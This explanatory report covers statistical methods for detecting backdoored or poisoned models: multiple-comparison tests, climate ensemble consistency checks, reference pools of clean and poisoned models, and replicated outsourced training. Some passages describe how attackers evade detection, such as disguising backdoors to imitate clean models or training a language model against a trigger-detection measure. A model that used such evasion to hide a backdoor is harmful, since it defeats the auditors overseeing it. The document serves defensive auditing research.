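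If only one of five poisoned models reacts to the trigger, averaging can hide it. Suppose that model shifts by 6 megawatts and the other four behave like clean models. The average shift is then 1.2 megawatts, which doesn't describe any of the five. Ranking the shifts doesn't help either, because with five clean and five poisoned models, a poisoned one will have the largest shift half the time by chance. The experimenter should therefore also compare each poisoned model with the clean ones. If the clean models' shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 megawatts, 6 megawatts is nearly four times the limit for five clean runs, and still far outside a stricter limit that accounts for checking five models.

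An auditor usually has only one model trained on the suspect data. If the poison works in 20 percent of runs, that model will probably have no working backdoor, and its outputs may be indistinguishable from a clean model's. The poison would still be in the data, and would again have a 20 percent chance of producing a backdoor the next time the operator retrained the model.

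## How can a small local effect be found without mistaking chance for a pattern?

A backdoor may change only the forecast for one substation a few steps ahead. An auditor who doesn't know where to look has to compare the suspect model with the clean models at every substation and every forecast step. With 300 substations and 12 steps, that is 3,600 comparisons. If she flags every output with a p-value below 1 percent, she will flag about 36 on average even when the suspect model is clean. Forecasts for neighbouring steps tend to have similar errors, so these false flags can also form clusters that look like a planted effect.

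The 1.6-megawatt gap looks like much weaker evidence after such a search. Suppose clean forecasts are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 megawatts, and the auditor knows their averages exactly. A clean model then has only a 0.14 percent chance of a gap that large at a substation chosen in advance. But about 34 percent of clean models would have at least one such gap among 300 forecasts, and 99 percent would among 3,600.

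### Stricter thresholds

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false alarm in the whole search. The simplest way to control it, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the rate at 5 percent over 3,600 comparisons, the auditor can flag only p-values below 0.0014 percent. With ten clean runs, her limit for a single forecast rises from 1.19 to about 4.4 megawatts, so she would probably miss a planted shift of 3 megawatts. Even with unlimited clean runs, the limit would be about 2.2 megawatts. P-values this small also depend on the far tails of the distribution, where the assumption of normality is least reliable.

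The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged outputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits it by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest *k* for which

***k*-th smallest p-value ≤ *q* × *k* / number of comparisons**

Here *q* is the accepted share of false alarms, often 5 percent. The procedure flags the *k* outputs with the smallest p-values. Suppose a backdoor distorts 7 forecast steps at 90 substations, or 630 of the 3,600 outputs. If all 630 have p-values below 0.875 percent, the procedure flags them all. With ten clean runs, a gap of only about 1.75 megawatts at each output is enough to meet that threshold. If a backdoor distorts only one output, the threshold is as strict as Bonferroni's.

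Kelleher and Mahajan (2026), in *Enhanced climate reproducibility testing with false discovery rate correction*, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a test of whether a modified climate model still produces the same climate. The test compares 30 runs of each version on about 120 outputs. An older version of the test counted the outputs with p-values below 5 percent and raised an alarm when the count passed a threshold of about 11. This method can miss a change that is very strong in a few outputs and absent elsewhere, which is how a backdoor may behave. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, even one flagged output raises the alarm. The false alarm rate still fell from 4.8 to 3.3 percent on average, and the chance of detecting a 5 percent change in one cloud-related setting rose from just over 80 percent to just over 90 percent.

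### Ranking each run's largest deviation

A maximum-statistic test uses the clean runs themselves to find out how large the largest chance deviation usually is. The reasoning, as *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* explains, is that at least one output exceeds a threshold if and only if the largest one does. Controlling false alarms for the largest deviation therefore controls them for the whole search. With *m* clean runs and one suspect, the auditor proceeds as follows:

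1. Set one run aside. For each output, subtract the average of the other *m* runs from this run's value and divide by their standard deviation.
2. Record the run's largest deviation over all outputs, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat this for every run, including the suspect.
4. Calculate the share of the *m* + 1 runs whose largest deviation is at least as big as the suspect's. This share is the p-value.

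In an invented example, four clean models forecast 25.1, 24.7, 25.0 and 25.2 megawatts at substation B, and the suspect model forecasts 27.0. The clean forecasts average 25.0, with a standard deviation of 0.216, so the suspect model deviates by 2.0 / 0.216 ≈ 9.26 standard deviations. The table gives this deviation for three substations.

| Run | Substation A | Substation B | Substation C | Largest, ignoring sign |
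|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | −0.50 | −0.36 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Clean 2 | 2.20 | −0.92 | −3.10 | 3.10 |
| Clean 3 | −2.20 | −0.49 | −0.32 | 2.20 |
| Clean 4 | 0.50 | −0.24 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Suspect | 0.00 | 9.26 | 0.21 | 9.26 |

The second clean model is 3.1 standard deviations below the others at substation C, which would look alarming on its own. The suspect has the largest value of the five models, so its p-value is 1/5. With 19 clean runs, the p-value could be as low as 1/20, or 0.05, whether the search covered 3 outputs or 3,600. Ranking the models separately at each output and then applying the Bonferroni correction would take about 72,000 models to reach the same threshold for 3,600 outputs.

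The auditor has to leave each clean run out of its own comparison group, as she does with the suspect. A run included in a set of ten can be at most 2.85 standard deviations from the set's average, but the suspect's deviation from ten other runs has no limit. If she left out only the suspect, a clean suspect would too often show the largest deviation.

The test also handles correlated outputs. It keeps each run's 3,600 forecasts together, so correlations affect the largest deviation in the same way for the suspect and the clean runs. Under the earlier assumptions, half of all clean runs deviate by at least 1.9 megawatts somewhere among 3,600 independent forecasts. If the 12 steps at each substation were perfectly correlated, there would in effect be only 300 forecasts, and the figure would fall to 1.5 megawatts. The test accounts for this difference without requiring the auditor to estimate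 the correlations. The Bonferroni correction divides by 3,600 in both cases, so the test's advantage over it is greatest when the outputs are strongly correlated. *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* describes the maximum-statistic test as more conservative than Benjamini–Hochberg but much less severe than Bonferroni.

Brain-imaging researchers, who often test many thousands of locations at once, have extended this method. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* describes how to strengthen the evidence at each point using connected points before taking the maximum. An auditor looking for a planted bulge could similarly average each forecast over seven consecutive steps, provided she chose the window in advance and treated every run alike. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* explains how to give each location its own corrected p-value,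 which is the share of the recorded maxima that are at least as large as that location's value. In the table, the corrected p-value is 1/5 for substation B and 1 for the other two, so the result also shows where the suspect is unusual.

The search includes every measure the auditor tries. *Mega-analysis methods in ENIGMA* makes this point about brain studies that test both the thickness and area of the cortex. If the auditor repeats her 3,600 comparisons with ten candidate triggers, each run has 36,000 deviations, and she should take the maximum over all 36,000.

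### Which runs can stand in for one another

The ranking is valid only if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that if the suspect is clean, swapping it with any clean run would not change the probability of any result. The clean runs therefore need the same data, architecture, recipe and training length as a clean suspect would have had. A corrected meter in the suspect's data would also break this condition, so a low p-value doesn't distinguish it from poison.

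Hours within a run are not exchangeable, because a forecast error at noon tends to continue at one o'clock. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* describes the same problem with successive brain scans of one person. When the scans are correlated in time, researchers studying a group can treat the people as exchangeable, but not the scans. The auditor should likewise shuffle whole runs rather than individual hours.

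The clean runs may also be too closely related to one another. *Fast and powerful genome wide association of dense genetic data* warns that a permutation test is invalid if it ignores dependence between individuals. Clean models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are a bit like siblings, so a suspect fine-tuned from a different pretrained model might stand out from all of them even if nobody had poisoned it.

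### Testing a finding again

A search tends to exaggerate the size of an effect because it picks out the outputs where chance added to any real effect. One safeguard is to search on half the test days and measure the gap again on the other half. If the gap came from a few odd days, it should shrink or disappear.

Testing the suspect model on new days can't rule out the random seed as the cause of the effect, because the model is still the same. New clean runs help check whether the first ones agreed unusually closely at the selected substation, but the auditor still chose that substation because the suspect model was most extreme there.

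The auditor can remove that selection only by training new models on the suspect data. She can train five and check whether they also forecast too much at the same substation and step, compared with five new clean models. Because she chose that output before the new runs, she can use the ordinary limit for a single comparison, which was 0.73 megawatts in the earlier example. If she has the suspect model but not its training data, she must rely on the maximum-statistic test to allow for the search.

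### How climate modellers check for unwanted changes

Climate modellers have a similar problem when they change their software or hardware. A new computer or compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) can alter the last digits of a calculation, which changes the course of the simulated weather. The modellers need to know whether the new results reflect ordinary variation in the weather or a mistake. For the Community Earth System Model, a widely used climate model, they used to simulate about 400 years on the new machine and ask a senior scientist to judge the output.

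Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015) replaced this with a statistical test in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*. They ran the accepted version 151 times for one simulated year each, changing the starting temperatures by only about one part in a hundred trillion. These runs form the control ensemble, and their spread shows how much results vary when nothing important has changed.

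The test averages each of 120 variables over the whole globe and puts them on a common scale. Principal component analysis then combines them into summary variables, called components, that are uncorrelated across the ensemble. The components also capture relationships between variables. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, give the example of heavy rain and a cloudless sky, each of which may be normal although the combination is very strange. Similarly, if the forecasts for two substations nearly always rise together, a rise in only one could reveal a problem.

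To test a change, the modellers run the new version three times and look at the first 50 components. A component fails in a run if it is more than 2 standard deviations from the ensemble average. The new version fails overall if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

The false-alarm rate follows in three steps. A normally distributed component fails in one run with probability *r* = 0.0455. It fails in at least two of three runs with probability

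***p* = 3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³ ≈ 0.006**

The chance that at least three of 50 independent components do so is then

**1 − P(0 fail) − P(1 fails) − P(2 fail) ≈ 0.0035**

Hammerling, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Contained Chaos*, report this theoretical rate of 0.35 percent and an observed rate of 0.5 percent. The observed rate is higher partly because a limited ensemble tends to underestimate the spread of the smaller components, so ordinary runs fall outside those components' limits too often.

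More components mean more chances for a false alarm. A recent version of the model has 275 usable variables, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues needed 130 components to capture 95 percent of the variation. Under the old rule, the theoretical false-alarm rate would have been about 4.4 percent. They widened the limit to 2.24 standard deviations and recommended 1,800 control runs to keep the rate near 0.5 percent. That many runs is practical because each now lasts only seven time steps instead of a year.

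### Real faults and missed changes

The test exposed errors in an upgrade to the model's sea-ice code. The upgrade was not supposed to change the climate, and the sea-ice code had passed its own tests. When Baker and colleagues ran the consistency test with three compilers, the new version failed each time, with 19 or 20 components outside their limits, compared with at most one for the old version. The resulting investigation found several errors in how the new code handled a fixed distribution of ice, along with settings that needed adjusting.

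Price-Broncucia and colleagues rewrote a small piece of an atmospheric model correctly, then made a faulty version by introducing a common programming mistake, a count that is off by one. The two versions differed from the original in horizontal wind by almost the same typical amount, 0.12430 for the correct version and 0.12436 for the faulty one, so a direct comparison of two runs would hardly have distinguished them. They then ran each version 30 times and applied the test to every possible set of three runs. The correct version failed 0.22 percent of these tests, and the faulty one failed all of them.

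Some failures are much harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues also tested eight other machines, one of them with two compilers. Three machines failed narrowly, with four or five components outside their limits. The researchers ran seven more sets of simulations on two of these three machines, and some sets passed while others failed. They called these cases borderline, which a single test would not have shown.

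A clear failure may also have an innocent cause. Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases*, describe spending several months on a discrepancy between two supercomputers. According to Hammerling and colleagues, the cause was a processor instruction that multiplies and adds in one operation. It rounds once instead of twice, so it should if anything be more accurate, but the test can only show that two versions differ, not which one is right.

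Averaging over the globe can hide a real change. Baker and colleagues tried 11 changes that scientists expected to alter the climate, and one still passed the test because it mainly affected small-scale behaviour and extremes, which barely move a yearly global average. Averaging over 300 substations would hide a local backdoor in the same way. For the ocean model, which has fewer variables and more uneven variability, Hammerling and colleagues describe a version of the test that compares each location with the ensemble's spread at that location.

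### Locating the difference

The standard test returns only a pass or a fail, so it can't be used to locate the problem. Milroy and colleagues narrow the search by finding the variables whose values in the new runs lie farthest from the ensemble, relative to its spread. They also fit a simple model to distinguish new runs from control runs using as few variables as possible, usually about five.

Dalmasso, Vincent and colleagues (2020), in *HECT*, propose to do without most of the averaging. A single short run produces about 1.7 billion numbers, and their High-dimensional Ensemble Consistency Testing would train a classifier, such as a neural network, to tell test runs from control runs using much more of this detail. For each run, the classifier estimates the probability that it is a test run. The test statistic is

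***T* = average of (estimated probability − overall share of test runs)²**

Of the 354 runs, 350 are controls and 4, or 1.1 percent, are test runs. If the two groups are indistinguishable, every run should have a 1.1 percent probability of being a test run, whatever its features. The classifier's estimates will still vary by chance, so the researchers recalculate *T* on sets of runs with no real difference to see how large it usually gets.

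A classifier given the whole map could detect a change in one region that a global average would hide, and one given the whole sequence could detect a change at a particular time. The features that move the probability away from the overall share would show where the groups differ. The 2020 paper describes the climate experiments only as plans, so it doesn't show how well the method finds real faults.

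An auditor could train a similar classifier to recognise the suspect model's forecasts. If it succeeded mainly on steps 3 to 9 at one substation, she would investigate those forecasts. But with enough forecasts, a classifier can probably learn to recognise any single model, clean or poisoned, so she would have to repeat the exercise with each clean model in place of the suspect and rank the results, as in the maximum-statistic test.

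### What doesn't carry over from climate models

A climate ensemble varies the starting conditions of one fixed program, while each training run produces a new model. This difference may matter less than it seems for long training, since Jordan found that a tiny change to one weight had about the same effect as a new seed. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Climate modellers can do 1,800 runs of seven time steps, but few auditors could train 1,800 forecasting models, and shorter training runs would give the wrong spread. The pass rule also requires three runs of the new version, and an auditor often has only one suspect model.

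Programming errors in a climate model are easier to find than backdoors. Milroy and colleagues note that most changes spread quickly through the simulated atmosphere and affect most variables. Hammerling and colleagues say it is hard to find a real error that their test misses. A backdoor may stay hidden until its trigger appears, so a poisoned model could pass a similar test.

Unlike a programming error, an attacker can adapt to the test. If the auditor keeps only the components that vary most among clean models, the attacker can choose a target pattern that hardly affects them. The false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent measures how often the test rejects a harmless change, not how often it would miss a deliberate one.

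## Can reference models or repeated training expose a poisoned model?

Ranking a suspect model among clean models shows only whether it is unusual. An auditor who also trains some poisoned models can check which group the suspect resembles. A customer with access to several training providers can instead have them all repeat the same short piece of training, which gives ordinary variation little time to build up.

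### A pool of clean and poisoned models

In the consumer protection scenario that Berta and colleagues call mystery shopping, the authority looks for semantic backdoors in an image classifier. A semantic backdoor makes the model assign a whole category of unrelated images to the attacker's chosen class, without a fixed trigger pattern like the white square. For example, the model might label pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses.

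The authority trains 14 clean models with the agreed data and recipe, changing only the seeds. It then trains 14 poisoned models, adding images of something else to one randomly chosen class for each. For CIFAR-10, the added images come from a random category of a related dataset, CIFAR-100. The authority excludes the category that clean models are already most likely to assign to the attacked class, because that would be close to a natural backdoor.

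The suspect's score is its typical distance from the clean models:

**score = median of the distances from the suspect to each clean model**

Scoring a suspect model by its median distance from the clean models keeps one unusual clean run from distorting the result. If its distances from five clean models are 0.21, 0.22, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.90, the median is 0.24, while the mean is 0.36.

### Measuring the distance between two models

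Comparing weights directly can be misleading, because two networks with the same neurons in a different order have very different lists of weights and behave identically. Berta and colleagues therefore give both models the same images and compare the outputs. They use the raw score that a model gives each class before it converts the scores into probabilities. For two lists of scores *a* and *b*, the cosine distance is

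**1 − (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)**

Suppose one model scores an image 4, 1 and 0 for cat, horse and ship. A model that scores it 8, 2 and 0 is at distance 0 from the first because the proportions are the same. A model that scores it 1, 4 and 0 is at distance 1 − 8/17, or about 0.53. The method uses the standard deviation of these distances over all the images as the overall distance between two models. This standard deviation is large when the models agree on most images and differ sharply on a few.

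A model's raw scores contain more information than its final label. Two models may both label a photograph "cat" while giving very different scores to "horse". This may be why the method can work on ordinary test images, even though the poisoned models classify those images about as accurately as clean ones. Berta and colleagues also found that the poisoned models often assigned images unrelated to the backdoor to the poisoned class, so the poison had changed the models more than the attacker needed.

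They tried five sets of images: the training images, the test images, random noise, test images altered to raise the model's error, and "inverted" images generated from the suspect model. A program makes each inverted image by searching for a picture that the suspect confidently puts in a class but represents internally very differently from a genuine member of that class. For a model trained to label fruit as horses, the search produced fruit-like pictures for the horse class.

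These distances would need changing for the substation forecasts. If one model forecasts 40, 42 and 44 megawatts and another forecasts 5 percent more at every step, the cosine distance between them is 0. The gap in megawatts would show the difference, but the standard deviation of the gaps would not change if a poison raised every forecast by the same amount. An auditor would do better to record the average gap and its spread, and to include unusual histories among the inputs, since a backdoor may leave ordinary forecasts unchanged.

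### Setting the threshold with Youden's J

The authority calls a model poisoned if its score is above a threshold. It chooses the threshold that gives the highest value of Youden's J on its own models:

**J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1**

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned models that the test flags, and the true negative rate is the share of clean models that it passes. Perfect classification scores 1. Guessing scores 0 on average, and so does flagging every model.

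In an invented example, five clean models score 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.36, and five poisoned ones score 0.31, 0.38, 0.41, 0.45 and 0.50.

| Threshold | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models passed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.33 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.37 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.8 |

The thresholds of 0.29 and 0.37 are equally good by this measure. Berta and colleagues break such ties by taking the higher threshold, so a suspect model with a score of 0.40 counts as poisoned and one with 0.34 as clean.

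J weights both error rates equally, which may not suit the authority. Suppose 1 percent of providers plant backdoors and the test misjudges about 7 percent of honest providers and 7 percent of dishonest ones. J is then 0.86, but about 88 percent of the providers the test flags are honest. Berta and colleagues note that the authority can replace J with a measure that matches its priorities, such as one that penalises false accusations more heavily.

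### How well the pool separates the models

To test the method, Berta and colleagues treated each of the 28 models in turn as the suspect and used the other 27 to set the threshold. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet.

They also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which a program slightly alters each training image to maximise the model's error and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. The maximum alteration sets the robustness level, and here it was 4/255 or 8/255 of each colour value's full range.

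The table shows J for the pool method with several sets of images, and for three existing methods. ModelDiff measures the distance between two models by comparing how each one's output changes when an image is altered to mislead it. K-Arm searches a single model for a small pattern that would switch images from one class to another. SCALE-UP checks whether a model's prediction for an image stays the same when the image's pixel values are scaled.

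| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, 4/255 | Imagenette, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Pool, altered test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Pool, inverted images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Pool, random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
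| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SCALE-UP, test images | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

K-Arm probably fails because it searches for a small pattern, which semantic backdoors don't have. ModelDiff does much better, but Berta and colleagues gave it the same reference pool as their own method, so its results also support comparing a suspect model with known models.

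With 14 models of each kind, a J of 0.86 means 26 of 28 verdicts were correct, and 1.00 means all 28 were. On the ordinary test images, adversarial training therefore added only two correct verdicts, and on Imagenette this advantage disappears at the higher robustness level. The stronger evidence is that adversarially trained pools did better overall across the many distance measures tested.

Berta and colleagues give no formal explanation for this. Perhaps ordinary training lets each run rely on different faint details in the images, and adversarial training discourages this. Clean models trained adversarially would then be more alike, and the poison's effect would be easier to see. On CIFAR-10, though, the adversarially trained models also used a million extra artificial images and were trained for longer, so the improvement there may not come from adversarial training alone.

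The table probably overstates somewhat how well the method works. The researchers chose the cosine distance and the standard deviation after trying every combination of five image sets, five distances and four ways of combining them on four of the table's six pools. With those choices fixed, J on the test images was 0.86 to 1.00 for three other network architectures trained on CIFAR-10, but only 0.43 for a dataset of dog breeds and 0.50 for one of faces, both with ordinary training. For these two datasets, J was higher with other image sets, at 0.79 on the altered dog pictures and 0.71 on the training images of faces. The authority can pick a task on which the method works well, but it should confirm this on models it did not use to make that choice.

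Even with a perfect J, the false-alarm rate remains uncertain. Testing 14 clean models without a false alarm shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 19 percent. An authority would need to test more clean models to show that false alarms are rare before publicly accusing a provider.

### Pools of dozens and pools of thousands

Earlier methods train a second machine-learning model to distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) train many small "shadow" models, some clean and some poisoned with a wide variety of triggers. They feed each shadow model the same ten inputs and train a meta-classifier to tell from the outputs whether a model is poisoned. During training, they also adjust the ten inputs to make poisoned models as easy as possible to identify.

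Across tasks involving images, speech, text and tables, the average AUC was 97 percent. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Training the shadow models required only a clean dataset 2 percent as large as the suspect model's training set.

The main obstacle is the number of models needed. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) puts the number at several thousand for this method. *TRIGS* (2023), a later detector, used 500 clean and 500 poisoned shadow models, but performed only slightly worse with 250 in total. Berta and colleagues need far fewer because their method fits only one number, the threshold, whereas a meta-classifier must learn which output features matter.

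A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable verdict, because AUC measures only how well the scores rank the models. Xu and colleagues' method sets its threshold at the median score of the shadow models. When *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) tested the method on 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, the scores were generally above that threshold, so it would have flagged the clean models too. If the method flags all 40 models, J is 0 no matter how well the scores rank them. So an auditor has to check the threshold on separate models of known status.

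Berta and colleagues measured how pool size affects their own method by training 50 clean and 50 poisoned models on Imagenette. They set aside ten of each for testing and used the rest to draw random pools containing 2 to 40 models of each kind, with 500 pools of each size. Adding models helped when the pool was very small and made little difference after that.

Training the pool still takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, but the authority can reuse the pool for many providers as long as the test task stays secret.

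Some detectors examine a model's weights instead of its outputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme in which teams competed to find planted backdoors. One detector calculated simple statistics of each model's weights and learned to separate clean models from poisoned ones. Its AUC was 0.95 on language processing and 0.75 on object detection. On malware detection, it was 0.99 in the first round and 0.72 in the third.

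Reese and colleagues conclude that this approach works best on small models with a reference set, and much less well on large, complex ones. They argue that this is because a small network has to change noticeably to hold a backdoor, while a large one has spare capacity in which many slight changes can produce the same effect. They add that comparisons between model sizes are uncertain because the architectures and the number of measured features also differ.

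### When the provider knows about the test

A threshold based on one kind of poison may not suit another. Berta and colleagues tested this with a provider that knows the detection method and trains its poisoned model to imitate a clean one on ordinary images. Detection then worked best with inverted images, which the authority generates from the finished model, possibly because the provider can more easily train its model to match a clean one on images it already knows. The strongest imitation also made the backdoors harder to activate.

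In the most demanding test, the suspect models included some with ordinary backdoors and some with disguised ones, as did the pool. J averaged 0.68 for inverted images and 0.39 for test images with 28 reference models, and 0.72 and 0.48 with all 180. A meta-classifier trained on the same 180 models reached only 0.28, but it was designed for training and test models that share a trigger pattern, which these did not.

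Adding more reference models therefore raised J much less than choosing better inputs did. Both figures are far below the 1.00 for adversarially trained Imagenette models without disguise. A provider may find a better disguise than the one the researchers tried, and the number of possible semantic backdoors is unlimited.

An auditor could avoid guessing the attacker's method by setting the threshold from clean models alone, as in the earlier tests. Xu and colleagues trained a meta-classifier only on clean models, and it sometimes worked well and sometimes failed. A threshold based on clean models can control false alarms, but without some poisoned models to test, the auditor doesn't know how many backdoors it would miss.

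### When the recipe doesn't match

Berta and colleagues warn that their test could flag a provider that saved money by training for fewer epochs, or a careless one that misread the instructions. The customer could justifiably complain in either case, even though the model would have no backdoor.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured the effect of a mismatched recipe. The method starts from a trusted language model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each word or word fragment. The raw measurements are almost useless because even two unrelated clean versions give similar rankings (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore calculates how many standard deviations the suspect model's value lies above the average for the clean versions. By this measure, part of the trigger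 phrase ranked first among the eligible words in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts.

The same method raised false alarms for two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor in that test. An auditor should therefore vary the training recipe in a few clean runs to see which innocent differences trigger false alarms.

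In small language models of up to about half a billion parameters, Khilar found that an attacker who knew the measure could train against it. The backdoor still worked every time, but the trigger no longer ranked first.

### Repeating short stretches of training

A customer without the computing power for a reference pool can instead compare models trained by several providers. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called Replicate Training To Detect. One main provider trains the model in short stretches and returns the weights after each. For randomly chosen stretches, the customer also sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to other providers. Honest providers should return similar models, while a provider that is also teaching the model a backdoor should return a noticeably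 different one.

Shorter stretches reduce training variation because the copies start from identical weights and have fewer steps to drift apart. After a single step on the same examples, only tiny differences caused by hardware and software would remain. But very short stretches require constant uploading and downloading, and some providers may refuse such small jobs. Jia and colleagues mostly used 2,000 steps, about five passes through CIFAR-10, and found that honest models stayed close together for stretches of 400 to 4,000 steps.

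The method's accuracy also depends on the stage of training. It was about 99.6 percent halfway through, but only 74 percent for a stretch that began with random starting weights. The choice of examples in the first few steps can send two honest runs in quite different directions. Raising the learning rate tenfold also spread the honest models further apart and made detection less reliable. Jia and colleagues regard the weakness at the start as minor, because later training tends to erase a backdoor planted that early.

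The models are compared using a distance called Zest. It covers up parts of a reference image, records how a model's answer changes, and estimates how much each part contributes to each class. It repeats this for many images to build a list of contributions that describes the model's behaviour, then takes the cosine distance between two models' lists. Distances based on weights were easier to evade, because a malicious provider could make smaller adjustments at each step, keep its weights close to the starting point and still plant a backdoor.

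### Finding the honest providers

The main experiment had eight honest providers and eight malicious ones, and each malicious provider used a different backdoor. The sixteen models form 120 pairs: 28 honest, 28 malicious, and 64 mixed. The customer sees only the 120 distances but is assumed to know that at least eight providers are honest.

The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the 120 distances from smallest to largest.
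2. Look at every run of 28 neighbouring distances in this list and keep the one with the smallest variance. These should be the distances between honest models, since malicious providers with different backdoors differ from honest ones, and from one another, by widely varying amounts.
3. Take the 15 distances from the main provider's model to the others. If the provider is honest, seven of them should be distances to other honest models.
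4. Compare each run of seven neighbouring distances among those 15 with the 28 from step 2, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. For every value, it calculates the share of each set at or below that value, and its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If all 28 distances in the honest cluster are below 0.1 and all seven of the provider's distances are above it, the difference at 0.1 is 1, the largest possible. A low p-value is then evidence that the provider did something different from the honest providers.

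The printed algorithm reverses the final decision by labeling the provider benign when the p-value is below 0.01. In the paper's text, honesty is the null hypothesis, so a p-value below 0.01 should be evidence against the provider. The results agree with the text, since the average p-value was at least 0.65 for honest providers and below 0.001 for every malicious provider. A correct implementation would pass a provider if at least one of its runs of seven has a p-value of 0.01 or more, and flag it otherwise.

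Jia and colleagues repeated the experiment 15 times with different datasets and training settings, checking all 16 providers each time. The method classified 239 of the 240 correctly. It detected all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one honest provider. They point out that a cut-off of 0.001 would have avoided this mistake, but they could only know this after seeing the results, so the lower cut-off needs testing on new runs.

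The verdict covers only one stretch of training. In some of the experiments, the starting weights already contained a backdoor, and the method correctly cleared the providers that trained honestly from there. The method would also miss poison in the customer's own data. If someone tampered with the substation records before the operator sent them out, honest providers would all train on the same poison and their models would agree. Mystery shopping has the same limitation, because the authority supplies the training data and assumes it is clean.

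Neither study tested forecasting models. Zest works only for models that sort inputs into classes, so the network operator would need a distance measure based on forecasts.

### What it costs to catch a brief attack

A malicious provider might tamper with only a small part of training. If a single altered step were enough to plant a lasting backdoor, and the test never failed, the chance of catching it would be the share of training that the customer checks:

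**chance of detection = stretches checked × steps per stretch / total steps**

A typical CIFAR-10 run in the study has 45 stretches of 2,000 steps, or 90,000 steps in total. Checking five stretches gives

**5 × 2,000 / 90,000 ≈ 11%**

All the other providers must repeat each checked stretch of training, so the extra training is the number of checked steps times the number of other providers. The table shows this amount in full training runs.

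| Stretches checked | Chance of catching a one-step attack | Extra training with 8 providers | Extra training with 16 providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 45 | 11% | 0.8 runs | 1.7 runs |
| 15 of 45 | 33% | 2.3 runs | 5 runs |
| 45 of 45 | 100% | 7 runs | 15 runs |

These figures leave out the smaller amount of computation needed to calculate the distances. They also describe the worst case, because models tend to forget a backdoor unless the attacker keeps reinforcing it. If the main provider had to tamper with ten of the 45 stretches, checking five at random would catch at least one of them about 73 percent of the time. The provider must not know in advance which stretches the customer will check, or it could behave honestly during those.

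### Too few providers, or providers that cooperate

With few honest providers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't produce a p-value low enough to meet the significance threshold. The two-sided p-value is smallest when the two sets of distances don't overlap. If the sets contain *a* and *b* distances, and we treat the distances as independent, that minimum is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a* + *b*.

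| Honest providers | Distances in the honest cluster | Distances tested for one provider | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 0.0000003 |

With three or four honest providers, even the most obvious backdoor can't produce a p-value below 0.01. In practice, Jia and colleagues found they needed about six honest providers for accuracy above 95 percent, whether the total was 8 or 22. For smaller groups they suggest an outlier rule, which separated the models perfectly in their tests, but they acknowledge its cut-off is arbitrary.

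The distances are not independent, so the p-values are less precise than they look. Each of the eight honest models appears in seven of the 28 distances. If one honest provider's hardware or software made its model slightly unusual, all seven of its distances would shift together. When the main provider is honest, the seven distances being tested are normally also among the 28 they are compared with, so the two sets look more alike than separate samples would.

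The p-value is much larger if the customer counts models instead of distances. Ranking one suspect against eight honest models by their typical distance from the others can't give a p-value below 1/9, or 0.11. The method's 239 correct verdicts out of 240 are better evidence, though the tests reused the same eight kinds of attack. The simulated providers ran on separate machines with different seeds, but real cloud companies may differ more in their hardware and software. A customer should therefore measure how far apart honest companies' models are before relying on the test.

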